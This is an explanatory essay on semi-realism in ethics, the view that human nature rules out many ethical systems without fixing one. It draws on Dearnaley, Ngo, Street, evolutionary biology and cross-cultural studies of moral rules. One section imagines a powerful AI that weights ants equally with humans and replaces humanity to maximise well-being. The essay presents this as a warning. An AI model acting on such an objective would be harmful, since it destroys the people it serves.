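# Semi-realism in ethics: moral requirements that limit the choice of an ethical system without settling it

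## What the position says and how it differs from realism and relativism

Semi-realism in ethics is the view that facts about humans and their society rule out many ethical systems without picking out a single correct one. An ethical system here means the rules, priorities and ways of settling conflicts that a society lives by, including its customs as well as its laws. Nearly all societies condemn incest, and nearly all value fairness in some form. But they differ widely on how to weigh individual freedom against group cohesion. Some leave marriage, faith and occupation to the individual, while others give the family or community a large say. Semi-realists hold that a code that encouraged incest or ignored fairness would suit human beings badly anywhere, but that people can live well in both freer and more cohesive societies.

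Roger Dearnaley, who writes on the forum LessWrong about how to make AI systems pursue what people want, argues in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* that human moral intuitions give clear answers to some questions and loose answers to others. He puts the balance between individual rights and group cohesion among the loose ones. He does not expect evolutionary theory to yield one optimum for it, since a flexible species would tend to form societies that fit their particular circumstances. In a reply to a reader, he adds that if people who grow up in a society under threat turned out to put consistently more weight on cohesion, that tendency might itself be an evolved adaptation. He would then count it as a conditional human value, under which cohesion matters more if there was danger in a person's formative years. The case is hypothetical and he cites no study for it, but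 it gives a reason not to read too much into the variety of human customs, because some of that variety could come from one common disposition at work in different conditions.

### Three claims

The position consists of two claims about how things are and one piece of advice.

Semi-realism holds that moral requirements exist. A requirement is a condition that an ethical system must meet to work for the people who would live under it. Some requirements come from the species' evolved psychology, and others from what a particular society needs and values. Dearnaley lists two. A society should run a very low risk of nuclear war, extinction and comparable disasters, and it should contain little that offends people's instinctive moral and aesthetic sense and plenty that pleases it, such as happy children, kittens and gardens. He argues that slavery fails both requirements because it makes a great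 many people miserable and strikes most others as unfair, and because a large, resentful underclass endangers everyone in an age of weapons of mass destruction.

More than one system meets the requirements. Requirements can be hard, meaning that a society may not break them, or soft, meaning that it may trade them off against other considerations. A system that meets all the hard requirements is admissible. Dearnaley says he would be delighted to find several systems that satisfy his criteria and would leave the choice among them to a society's taste and culture. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he describes human moral intuitions as ranking some pairs of outcomes and leaving others unranked. A great many complete rankings are consistent with these intuitions, while a great many others are not, such as that of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

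How much choice remains depends on where the designer starts. A designer starting from scratch has a wide range of options. In an existing society, whose members already have habits, loyalties and moral convictions, Dearnaley expects strong, specific constraints and only a few narrow areas of reasonable disagreement. Semi-realism is therefore compatible with a society that has only a few viable options, but it would be false of a society that had exactly one.

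The advice is that a society should meet the requirements well enough instead of maximising an ideal. This does not follow from the other two claims, since someone could accept that ten systems are admissible and still want an exhaustive search for the best of them. Dearnaley rejects such a search for his two criteria and asks a society only to satisfice, meaning to choose an option that meets a set standard.

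He has not been entirely consistent about this. In the comments under *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he denies that there is a single correct ethical system, or even a single best one, yet in the same sentence he speaks of a duty to reflect and try to pick the best available system that fits human moral intuitions and avoids disaster. If no system is best, "the best available" cannot mean the top of a ranking. He may mean only that people should keep looking for improvements, since he adds that they should keep reflecting and change their minds if needed. But a satisficer stops looking once a system meets the standard. The word "duty" also fits awkwardly with his rejection of moral realism.

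### Realism, anti-realism and relativism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, slavery was wrong even in a society where everybody accepted it, much as the earth went round the sun before anybody believed it did. Realists disagree about what makes such claims true. Naturalists say that ordinary facts do, such as facts about pleasure or human needs. Non-naturalists think moral facts are of their own kind and that no description in non-moral terms captures them.

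Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, but they explain moral talk in different ways. Error theorists hold that someone who says "murder is wrong" is trying to state a fact of this sort, but there are no such facts, so the sentence is false. Expressivists hold that the speaker is voicing disapproval rather than stating a fact. Both can oppose murder as strongly as a realist does.

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society or standpoint. "Polygamy is wrong" can then be true relative to one society and false relative to another, just as "it is noon" can be true in one time zone and false in the next. On the definition of realism given above, most relativists are anti-realists, because they hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on what some group of people thinks or feels. But the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defines realism less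 strictly, as the view that moral claims are literally true or false and that some of them are true, which a relativist can accept.

Semi-realism differs from the simplest kind of relativism in how it allows whole societies to be judged. If a society's own code is the only measure of right and wrong within it, an outsider has no ground for calling the code itself bad. A semi-realist can criticize a code that fails the people who live under it, even if most of them endorse it. The semi-realist can therefore object that a slave-holding society's system does not work for human beings, without claiming that it violates a moral truth. A person can hold both views, because relativism is about the truth of moral sentences and semi-realism is about the range of systems that humans can live with. A relativist may grant that "slavery is permissible" was true relative to ancient Sparta and still judge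 the Spartan system inadmissible.

Semi-realism is harder to distinguish from realism. The requirements rest on facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. For example, a man who has argued himself out of any belief in fairness will probably still be angry when a partner cheats him. A naturalist might say that these facts are the moral facts, which would make semi-realism a form of realism. But semi-realism differs from the realism of those who expect a complete and universal morality in two substantial ways. First, its requirements depend on what humans as a species are disposed to feel, so they might not hold for another intelligent species, whereas many realists look for truths that bind any rational being. Second, the requirements do not select one ethical system. A more modest naturalist can accept both points, agreeing that moral facts are facts about humans and that they sometimes leave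 a choice open, and would then disagree with the semi-realist about little except the word "moral".

### How many end points moral reflection has

In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests replacing the yes-or-no question about realism with the question of how far people's values converge or diverge as they come to understand the world better. This lets us compare these positions without first settling what moral facts are.

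Ngo starts from the claim that people state their values in terms of concepts, and that science changes those concepts. For example, people have attributed disease to curses, then to foul air, and now to bacteria. A person whose values refer to a concept people no longer use must restate them in the new terms. Ngo counts any reasonable restatement as moral progress, and he asks how many different outcomes such progress could have. His spectrum runs from many possible outcomes at the anti-realist end to only a few, or perhaps just one, at the realist end.

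Two of his examples show how the same discovery can bring people's ethical views closer together or move them apart. In the first, an egoist, who cares only about her own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's, are both convinced by the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. The utilitarian has little to revise. The egoist no longer has a single "future self" to care for, and if she is reasonable she will begin to care somewhat about people who are partly her, which brings her closer to the utilitarian. In the second, two people with almost the same ethics both make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and both come to see the mind as a collection of parts with different aims. One then decides that inner pressure through guilt is also coercion and tries to avoid it, while the other thinks that only coercion of other people counts.

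Semi-realism falls between the ends of this spectrum. Its adherents expect agreement that some systems are unacceptable and continuing disagreement about the rest. Its exact position depends on whose reflection one considers. If the starting points include every possible mind, including the paperclip machine, there is no reason to expect convergence on anything humans would recognise as morality. If they include only humans with ordinary social instincts, a good deal of convergence is plausible on prohibitions, but much less on trade-offs such as freedom against cohesion. Ngo thinks it is more useful to ask how large a set of starting commitments will converge than whether all of them will.

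One limit of Ngo's spectrum is that it depends heavily on the word "reasonable", since someone can always refuse to restate a value and carry on as though the old concept were sound. Ngo accepts that the scheme collapses into anti-realism without some constraint on what counts as reasonable, so he asks whether standards of rationality converge as understanding improves. He is more hopeful about this than about moral convergence, because results in probability theory and game theory keep narrowing what a rational agent can do. He had earlier defended the divergent end of the moral spectrum, but functional decision theory moved him some way from it. In that theory, an agent chooses as though settling the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running. A selfish agent who reasons this way can end up acting more like an altruist, and Ngo takes this as evidence that a better understanding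 of choice could bring different values closer together. He acknowledges that the theory is incomplete and not widely accepted.

Even if all human beings ended up with the same values, a traditional realist would not regard that as proof that the values are correct, since shared instincts alone might explain the agreement. Ngo's end points also differ somewhat from admissible systems. The end points are the values people would hold after a long process of learning, whereas an admissible system is one that a society could live by now, whether or not its members ever reflect further. The distinction matters for proposals that rely on the end of the process, such as coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can currently tell whether such a process converges, let alone whether it has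 a unique limit.

### Where the word comes from

Dearnaley used the word in passing, in a LessWrong discussion about whether evolution can explain where "ought" comes from. He rejected moral realism and accepted moral relativism, with morality relative to each society and, for some basic patterns, to the human species as a whole. But he allowed that one could argue for "a sort of 'semi-realism'" about some simple moral statements, such as that incest is bad, if the speaker puts "For humans" in front of them.

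The prefix in "For humans, incest is bad" makes the sentence a claim about the moral systems that humans commonly arrive at, and evidence can count for or against it. Dearnaley thought that other sexually reproducing species would probably evolve a similar taboo, because inbreeding brings out harmful genes, but he did not say this was certain. The claim also does not describe every individual, and he named sociopaths as people who lack part of the common pattern. When another participant asked whether it is wrong simply not to care about what one's society values, he answered that almost all societies consider it wrong, and insisted that this was a relative statement and not a realist one.

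The semi-realism of that comment is thus narrower than the position described here. It concerns a few near-universal judgements and does not mention the choice among several systems or the advice to satisfice. Those come from the essays that Dearnaley collected as *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*. His practical concern in them is that people who learn how to aim an AI at a goal will then have to choose the goal, and he asks how a particular human society can make reasoned choices between ethical systems. He also says there that he is not a moral universalist. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* states just as firmly that he is not a moral realist, and it does not use the word "semi-realism". Using the word for all three claims together extends his remark. The philosophers David Wong, David Copp, Philip Kitcher, Ken Binmore and Gerald Gaus have defended related views under other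 names.

Dearnaley tries to avoid realist language. When he writes "should" in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, he means that humans generally tend to judge so, that a strategy tends to increase an organism's evolutionary fitness, or that a design will leave its users happier. One reader accused him of hiding a moral demand in his warnings about human extinction. He replied that the warnings are conditional. If people do a certain thing, everyone will die, and those who do not want that outcome have a reason not to do it. He guesses that about 99.9 per cent of people do not want it.

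The reply is sound, because advice of this form doesn't depend on any moral truth, but it is weaker against the rare person who does want everyone to die. Dearnaley can tell such a person that almost nobody agrees and that others will try to stop him. A semi-realist cannot consistently add, as a realist would, that he is mistaken.

Two similar terms refer to views outside this debate. Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism to show how people can keep speaking of moral truth even if moral statements express attitudes. It does not address how many ethical systems are workable. Anjan Chakravartty's semirealism, in the philosophy of science, is a view about which parts of a successful scientific theory people have reason to believe.

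## Choosing an ethical system without assuming one

A society that wants to choose between ethical systems needs a standard for comparing them. Dearnaley argues that the standard cannot itself be an ethical one, because that would decide the result in advance. A utilitarian, for example, would mark down a code of individual rights because it sometimes forbids the act that would produce the greatest total well-being. A defender of rights would mark down utilitarianism because it sometimes allows people to sacrifice one person for the benefit of others.

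Dearnaley thinks this holds for ethical systems in general. Any consistent system ranks best by its own standards, so none provides a neutral way to choose between them. In *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* he concludes that the choice has to rest on something outside ethical philosophy. He and Seth Herd, a fellow LessWrong writer on AI alignment, discuss what that could be in the dialogue *After Alignment*. Dearnaley compares designing an ethical system to writing software for a society, which has to give its users what they want and run well. If most of the users are human, they will want fairness and dislike bloodshed and the pain of others, including animals. Whether the society would run well under a given system is a question for sociology and economics.

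The premise about self-preference is true of ultimate standards but not of the codes that societies live by. A utilitarian may find that people who constantly calculate consequences do more harm than people who simply keep their promises. He will then want society to teach the promise-keeping code and say little about utilitarianism. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to believe some other theory. A utilitarian can therefore compare several codes, none of them utilitarian, and learn which produces the most well-being. But he cannot show, without arguing in a circle, that total well-being is the right thing to measure.

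Rival ethical systems can also help a society choose, even if each ranks itself first, because they may all rule out the same codes. A utilitarian, a defender of rights and a religious traditionalist would all reject a code that allowed murder on a whim, so a society could exclude such codes on the basis of their agreement. This would narrow the choice without settling it, which is all a semi-realist is looking for. Dearnaley's conclusion that the standard must lie outside ethics is therefore stronger than his premises allow. However, somebody has to decide whose views count. If the paperclip machine's views count, there may be no agreement on anything, and anyone who wants to exclude the machine needs a reason.

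### The engineer's "ought"

An engineer who says that a bridge ought to have a certain beam means that without it the bridge will fall in a high wind. This "ought" presupposes a specification, here that the bridge must stand. Dearnaley uses this example in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* to explain what kind of "ought" his method can yield. In the same sense, if the members of a society want to live without blood feuds, and feuds break out wherever the courts favour one clan, then the society ought to have courts that favour none. Evidence could show that this is wrong, for instance by showing that feuds have some other cause.

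Like Dearnaley's warnings about extinction, an "ought" of this kind gives a person who rejects the goal no reason to act. Someone who wants the bridge to collapse has no reason to fit the beam. Dearnaley accepts this and says that he has lost, or at least not explained, the authority that people usually associate with the word. He sets the question of moral authority aside because he thinks that it is irrelevant to AI alignment and that he is unqualified to answer it.

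In the eighteenth century, David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. For example, facts about wind and steel don't imply that anybody ought to build a bridge. Adding that the townspeople want one doesn't change this, because that is also a statement of fact. "They ought to fit the beam" may just mean that the bridge will fall without it and that they don't want that to happen, which is still a statement of fact. If it means more than that, it relies on a further principle that people should take the means to their ends, and that principle doesn't follow from facts about wind loads.

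Dearnaley grants most of this. He writes that a critic who considers authority essential to "ought" would be right to say that his argument is still in the realm of "is". He suggests that he may only have shown which part of the word's meaning Hume's argument cuts off, and he chooses to work with what remains. On a modest reading, his method offers advice to people who share the goal, and what remains is enough for that. The townspeople want their bridge, so it would be odd for them to refuse the beam for lack of a proof that they should do what they want.

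Dearnaley also makes the stronger claim that evolution solves the problem of getting an "ought" from an "is". He observes that physics and chemistry contain no goals while psychology is full of them, and he argues that goals first appear in biology. Selection favours organisms that regulate their temperature, look for food and otherwise behave as though they were trying to survive and reproduce. In a species that lives in groups and depends on mutual help, it also favours shared expectations about how members treat each other, and hostility towards those who break them. If this is right, it explains why some creatures want things and object to unfairness, but it does not show that anyone ought to give them what they want. A reader asked Dearnaley whether he was only explaining how moral preferences arise or also claiming that people ought to treat the preferences of evolved beings as the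 true morality. He answered that he meant only the explanation.

He does not always keep to that answer. In the dialogue, he tells Herd that people need not give a thermostat's "wants" any moral weight of their own, because a designer chose them arbitrarily, whereas humans evolved to want things that matter for their survival and suffer without them. Herd remarks that this sounds like moral realism. Dearnaley replies, "You caught me!" and calls it a political and emotional argument in the realists' style. If the method is advice to people who share a goal, it makes no difference whether the goal came from evolution. Evolutionary fitness is not itself the goal either, although Dearnaley sometimes uses "optimal" in that sense. Many people want fewer children than would maximise their descendants, so a designer who works from what people want will give them contraceptives, while one who designed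 for fitness would not.

### Whether the practical standard is itself a morality

In the LessWrong discussion where Dearnaley used the word "semi-realism", another participant objected that his practical standard for judging moral systems is itself just a practical, vague, second-order moral system. Justifying that standard would require a third standard, and so on without end, but if it needs no justification, it is hard to see why the original systems needed one.

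A story in *By Which It May Be Judged*, a LessWrong essay, shows how much a seemingly neutral standard can settle. Three people find a pie that belongs to nobody. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take everyone's ideas about fairness equally into account. If Zaire calls his own demand fair and Xannon averages that proposal with Yancy's, Zaire gets two thirds of the pie and the others get a sixth each. Yancy could reasonably say that Xannon's rule is one more opinion about how to divide pies, and that it rewards whoever asks for the most.

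Dearnaley answered the objection by saying that evolutionary ethics supplies a single, though vague, foundation and that it belongs to science, so people can do better than agree to disagree. This does not answer the objection, because people can use science to work out what follows from a standard but not to choose the standard. A better answer is that if he is advising people who share a goal, the regress stops at something they already want, and they need no further standard in order to want it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethics without realism as an especially general form of deciding what to do. A person can reach a decision even if someone could always ask for another justification. Dearnaley's "ought" statements are descriptive, so the objector might not have disagreed, having said that the only coherent solution is to treat such statements as either false or a special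 type of descriptive statement.

The regress is a bigger problem where members of a society want different things. Some people will measure "how well the society would run" by wealth, and others by equality, piety or the birth rate. Dearnaley hopes people will agree on the merits of the consequences he predicts. Where they don't, a designer who picks one measure has taken a side in a moral dispute, and can persuade the other side only by appealing to goals that both sides still share.

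Herd makes almost the opposite complaint. He says Dearnaley's proposals stop being surprising once one sees that they are "almost a tautology", since they describe a system for giving humans what they want. Dearnaley gives votes to humans but not to animals or to AI systems aligned with human wishes, and Herd thinks a system meant to serve humans would naturally do this. The criticism applies even to the modest reading, because advice to do whatever serves your goals is empty without facts about what would serve them. "A bridge that must stand should be one that stands" is a tautology, but nobody can tell without calculation whether a particular beam will carry the load. When Dearnaley was working out these ideas for a novel, he assumed for several years that the AIs in his imagined society would have more votes than humans, before concluding that a fully aligned AI would not want moral weight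 of its own. He took a long time to see what followed from the goal, so the goal cannot be as uninformative as Herd suggests.

But the remark points to a difficulty that Dearnaley has not solved. Nobody can say what a society wants before deciding who belongs to it. Dearnaley calls this one of the most basic decisions a society makes, and he assumes only that the members include humans and nothing inherently incompatible with them. Yet he wanted a principled way to decide which beings should count, and the answer depends on whose wants go into the specification at the start. If landowners write it, they will ask how much they need to concede to their labourers, while the labourers would ask a different question. On this point the charge that he has assumed an ethical answer is correct, even if he offers only advice.

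### Street's dilemma and the standing of evolved values

Dearnaley builds on the wants that evolution has given people, while other philosophers cite the evolutionary origin of those wants as a reason to distrust them. In 2006 Sharon Street put a dilemma to moral realists. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. For example, people who cared for their children tended to leave more descendants, and few people today need an argument for caring for theirs. A realist must explain how selection is related to the moral truths. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human values had ended up near the truth. If there is a relation, the realist has to claim that our ancestors reproduced more successfully because they grasped moral truths. Street considers this poor science, because parents' care keeps their children alive, which is enough to explain why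 parents value it, and adding that it is truly good explains nothing more.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain evolutionary debunking arguments with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The trees might still be native to Australia, but you no longer have grounds for thinking so. Debunking arguments treat natural selection as the pill. They remove the justification for a value without showing that the value is mistaken.

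David Enoch has developed a realist reply, on which human values and moral truths can agree without either having influenced the other. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so evolved creatures will tend to value something that really is good. Critics object that Enoch's assumption is itself a value judgement, and the reliability of value judgements is what is in question. He can answer that nobody can show eyesight to be reliable without using it. That seems a fair defence against total scepticism, but Enoch's argument gives most support to values closely tied to survival, and many moral disagreements are about other values. Dale and Saad also mention that some philosophers reject debunking arguments because they think the same reasoning would discredit too many beliefs outside ethics.

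Dale and Saad ask what such arguments mean for people who must choose the values of a powerful AI system. If all human values were irreparably mistaken, these people would have no sound values to guide their choice. Telling the AI to follow whichever moral theory is true would not help, because that instruction would rest on another human value judgement. But Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are the least plausible, since it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up most of what one believes. Narrower arguments target particular values, such as retribution or the preference for one's own species.

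A successful argument lowers confidence in a value without proving it false, so the choosers need a policy for acting under moral uncertainty. A person who follows the theory she finds most credible will change course only if the argument changes which theory that is, whereas a person who weighs options by their expected value across several theories will respond to smaller shifts in confidence. The second policy requires a way to compare value between theories, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is hard to find. They favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over the decision.

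Street's dilemma does not directly threaten a semi-realist's requirements, because those requirements need not correspond to independent moral truths. Dale and Saad similarly argue that explaining where table manners came from could not debunk them, since people's attitudes settle what counts as good manners. The requirement that an ethical system not strike most people as grossly unfair depends on people's attitudes in much the same way. People who feel cheated tend to become angry and stop cooperating, whether or not the feeling corresponds to a moral truth.

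People may change their attitudes, however, when they learn where those attitudes came from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but who would give up this belief after reflecting on all the facts, including its evolutionary origin. If moral truth depends on what people would believe after such reflection, then evidence about evolution counts against her belief even without a moral truth independent of what people think. A requirement could lapse in a similar way. Suppose most people came to regard their desire for revenge as a leftover from a time before courts, and no longer wanted their society to satisfy it. A designer who works from what people want would then have to revise the specification.

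Those people might still feel vengeful. Debunking can persuade people to stop treating revenge, or favouritism towards their own group, as a purpose of their society, but the impulses will remain and the courts will still have to cope with them, just as engineers have to design a bridge to withstand wind even though that isn't the bridge's purpose. Debunking therefore doesn't weaken evolved intuitions as forecasts of how people will react, but it can weaken them as goals. Dearnaley gives no general rule for deciding which intuitions to treat as goals and which only as forecasts, and the members of a society will probably decide partly on moral grounds.

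### Equal weight for every sentient animal

In *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, Dearnaley considers the proposal that every sentient animal should count for as much as every human, which appeals to many people's sense of fairness. He treats an animal as sentient here if it has a nervous system with several neurons and uses it to sense and respond to the world in ways that help it survive. Ants easily qualify. He puts their number at about 20 quadrillion, the estimate that Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues published in 2022. With about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, that is about 2.4 million ants for every human.

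Dearnaley imagines a powerful AI that tries to maximise total well-being and values a good ant life as highly as a good human life. He estimates that an ant needs roughly a ten-millionth of the resources that a human needs, so the AI could greatly increase the total by replacing each person with about ten million ants. In the long run there would be no humans left, or perhaps a breeding population of about a hundred if the AI also had to prevent extinctions. The AI would also replace most of the ants with smaller animals, which need even fewer resources.

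Giving humans extra weight helps only if the difference is very large. Dearnaley tries a weight based on the logarithm of the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Humans have about 100 trillion synapses and ants about 100 million, so a human gets a weight of 14 and an ant 8. All the ants together would then outweigh all the humans by about 1.4 million to one. If weight were directly proportional to the number of synapses, a human would count for as much as a million ants. That is still too little, because by Dearnaley's figures one person's resources can support ten million ants, so the AI would gain tenfold by replacing people with ants. Its preference for small animals disappears only if weight is proportional to the resources each animal needs. Dearnaley admits that his only moral justification for this rule is that it produces the outcome he wants.

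Equal weight, combined with this kind of maximising, fails the requirement that the humans who adopt an ethical system survive under it. The requirement needs careful wording, because the AI could phase humans out through birth control and still let everyone who had voted for the system live a long and comfortable life. A rule against extinction would also be too weak, since a hundred survivors would satisfy it. Most people presumably want a large human society that continues after their deaths, and the system would not allow that.

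We can learn less from the case about moral concern for animals in general. Dearnaley says he has been told that equal worth for all sentient beings is the broad consensus among academic moral philosophers. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, describes a more limited change, in which many philosophers now think that sentience is sufficient for moral standing and many think that many invertebrates can be sentient. A being with moral standing counts for something, but it may count for much less than a human. When a reader raised this distinction, Dearnaley agreed that animals could have some weight and insisted only that anything close to equal weight was unsafe.

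Someone could also keep equal weight but give up the idea that adding happy individuals makes the world better. In the comments under *5. Moral Value for Sentient Animals*, a self-described friend of ants doubted that a vast increase in the ant population would benefit ants. If morality is about helping the animals that exist, there is no reason to remove humans to make room for more ants. Dearnaley replied that he had assumed a utilitarian sum, in which twice as many ants with good lives are twice as good.

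Less extreme principles may still carry some of the same risk. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They argue that all three authors endorse general principles that invite people to give human interests a radically lower priority, but then play down the implications and suggest relatively conservative measures.

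A utilitarian can accept Dearnaley's arithmetic but still reject his test. If an ant's happiness matters as much as a person's, then a world where ants have replaced humans is better, and requiring that humans survive assumes that humans matter more. The utilitarian might add that natural selection would have made humans care about their own survival whether or not it was important. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, whom Dale and Saad cite, argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone.

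The survival test begs the question if it is meant to prove that utilitarianism is false. Dearnaley cannot use it that way, since he does not believe that any ethical system is true in the realist's sense. He can use it to warn people who want human society to continue that this system would end it, and the warning is just as useful to them if evolution gave them that desire. He also thinks that the proposal extends human moral intuitions too far. They evolved to work among groups of 50 to 100 people, and he is not surprised that they break down when people apply them to every insect. This point will not persuade a utilitarian who reached impartiality by argument.

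Another commenter observed that every consistent ethical system will have some consequences that people dislike, because human intuitions conflict. A designer therefore cannot reject a system merely for having one unwelcome result. Extinction is a special case, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Dearnaley instead proposes letting animals count to the extent that humans care about them. Almost everyone finds animal suffering unpleasant, so a society built around human wants will try to limit cruelty. He calls this a loan of moral weight and concedes that the terms look arbitrary from the animals' side. He notes that most countries treat public cockfighting as a crime, yet people almost everywhere routinely slaughter chickens. Herd is fairly optimistic about such an arrangement, because he thinks people want to think well of themselves and would make animals' lives pleasant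 if it did not require too much sacrifice. But the arrangement does not protect an animal whose suffering no human sees or cares about, and a utilitarian will think that its pain matters just as much.

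## How evolved psychology limits which ethical systems work

A designer who builds an ethical system on what people want needs to know which wants are widely shared and hard to change. Biologists can explain why some wants would be both, and their explanation starts with the puzzle of why animals help each other. An animal that helps others to its own detriment should leave fewer offspring than one that accepts help and gives none, so a gene for helping ought to die out.

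### From natural selection to a requirement

William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping others can spread even if helpers have fewer offspring as a result, provided the help goes to relatives, because they may carry copies of the gene. Biologists call this kin selection. Hamilton's rule states that natural selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is the number of offspring the recipient can expect to gain, and C is the number the helper can expect to lose. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8.

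Suppose a woman can give up having one child and so enable her sister to raise three more. Then rB is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is greater than the cost of 1, so selection favours a disposition to help. For a cousin, rB would be 3/8, and selection would work against helping. Counting copies of the gene gives the same answer. The woman's own child would have had a one-half probability of inheriting the gene, so she gives up half a copy on average. Her sister carries it with a probability of one half and passes it to each child with a probability of one half, so three extra nieces and nephews carry three quarters of a copy on average. People help their relatives because they love their children and feel a special concern for their brothers and sisters, without doing this calculation.

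In 1971 Robert Trivers explained how selection can also favour help between unrelated animals, if they meet again and can return the favour. Suppose that a helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3, and that after each meeting the two meet again with probability w. If both always help, each gains 2 per meeting over an expected 1/(1 − w) meetings, or 2/(1 − w) in all. A cheat gains 3 at the first meeting and nothing afterwards, because the other person stops helping. Helping is therefore better when 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. A helper gains 20 if w is 0.9, but only 2.5 if w is 0.2, which is less than the cheat's 3. In general, helping is better when wB > C, where B is the recipient's gain and C is the helper's loss. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

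People who help on these terms have to notice cheats and refuse them. Anger at unfair treatment makes them do so without calculation, and gratitude and guilt keep honest exchanges going. Many people also punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. In bargaining experiments, for example, some players reject an insultingly small share of the money and so get nothing. Where such punishment is common, cheating is risky even among people who seldom meet.

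The evolutionary explanation of reciprocity depends on how our ancestors lived, which is hard to check. Thomas Pölzler (2017) points out in *Are moral judgements adaptations?* that selection would have favoured returning favours only if our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, and that they may already have lived in larger and looser groups than the explanation assumes. The evidence that people now resent being cheated is much stronger than the evidence for how they came to do so.

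Dispositions like these become requirements because rules that oppose them place a heavy burden on a society. If a law forbade parents to treat their own child better than any other child, the authorities would have to watch families closely. Parents would hide food and secretly trade favours, and those who obeyed would be unhappy. A society might still think the law worth having, but it would have to take these problems into account.

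### What people cannot do and what they can do only at a cost

In *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991), the philosopher Owen Flanagan asked moral theorists to respect the principle of minimal psychological realism. As quoted in the First Things review *The Complexities of Morality*, the principle requires that the character, decision-making and behaviour a moral theory prescribes be possible for creatures like us, or at least seem possible to us. A theory fails this test if it tells people to work out every consequence of every act before acting.

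Flanagan's test is easy to pass. An ideal need only "seem possible", so one that people wrongly believe they can reach also passes. An ideal can also be possible for a few people but hopeless as a rule for everybody. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required all its members to be celibate, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and now number a handful. Each Shaker showed that a person can live without sex, but the sect could survive only by recruiting people born outside it.

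The principle also does not single out one way of life. According to Choice's review of *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991), Flanagan argues that no single ideal of moral personality suits everyone. In the later *Naturalizing Ethics*, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong treat normative ethics as part of human ecology and combine this with what they call pluralistic relativism. On that approach, asking how people should live is somewhat like asking what a species needs to flourish in a given habitat, and more than one answer may be good.

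Most proposals that people call "against human nature" are possible but difficult to sustain. Nobody can love eight billion people as much as her own daughter, so an ethical system that required this would fail. But a tax inspector can treat her cousin like any other taxpayer. She may not want to, so governments that expect it also hire auditors, set rules about conflicts of interest and pay salaries high enough to make the job worth keeping. Many countries consider this worth the expense. They require impartiality at work and let the inspector favour her family at home, which is far cheaper than requiring impartiality everywhere.

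An impossibility creates a hard requirement, and a burden creates a soft one. A burden can grow until it has the same effect as an impossibility, for instance when so many people evade a rule that the rest stop keeping it. Finding out whether a particular rule is impossible or only burdensome requires looking at the rules people have lived under.

### Seven moral rules in 60 societies

If people everywhere share certain social dispositions, similar moral rules should appear in societies that had little contact with each other. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this for seven rules. They theorise that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, so they expected people everywhere to think it good to help their family, help their group, return favours and injuries, be brave, respect superiors, divide disputed goods fairly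 and respect property.

They drew a sample of 60 societies, chosen to represent the regions of the world, from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. For each society the archive holds at least 1,200 pages and the work of a trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year. They collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis read the 1,426 that the first two considered relevant. The coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

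The coders found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he feared nobody. Seven other passages about Chuuk treat respect for property as good. They found no society that considered any of the seven behaviours bad on balance.

Curry and colleagues did not find every rule in every society. Respect for property appeared in 90 per cent of the 60 societies and fairness in only 15 per cent, with an average of 4.4 rules per society. Much of the shortfall is probably due to gaps in what ethnographers wrote down, since societies with more text in the archive showed more of the rules. The low figure for fairness is also partly due to how it was defined. The coders first agreed poorly on it (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect)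 because the third coder had counted any praise of sharing, whereas Curry and colleagues wanted only cases in which people divided something to avoid a dispute.

The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the coding made unfavourable judgements hard to find. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as praise. Ethnographers also tend to describe customs in words that already contain approval, calling a warrior "brave" if his people admire him and "reckless" if they don't. Even so, a search of some 600,000 words for societies that condemn helping relatives or returning favours found none.

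The seven rules are also very broad. A rule against theft counted even if it protected only members of one's own group, so a people who raided their neighbours could still count as respecting property. Societies differed greatly in who could own what, and some allowed slavery, so a slave-holding society could satisfy all seven rules. People can also disagree about what fairness requires. In a comment printed with the study, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a joint sum. That player thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer.

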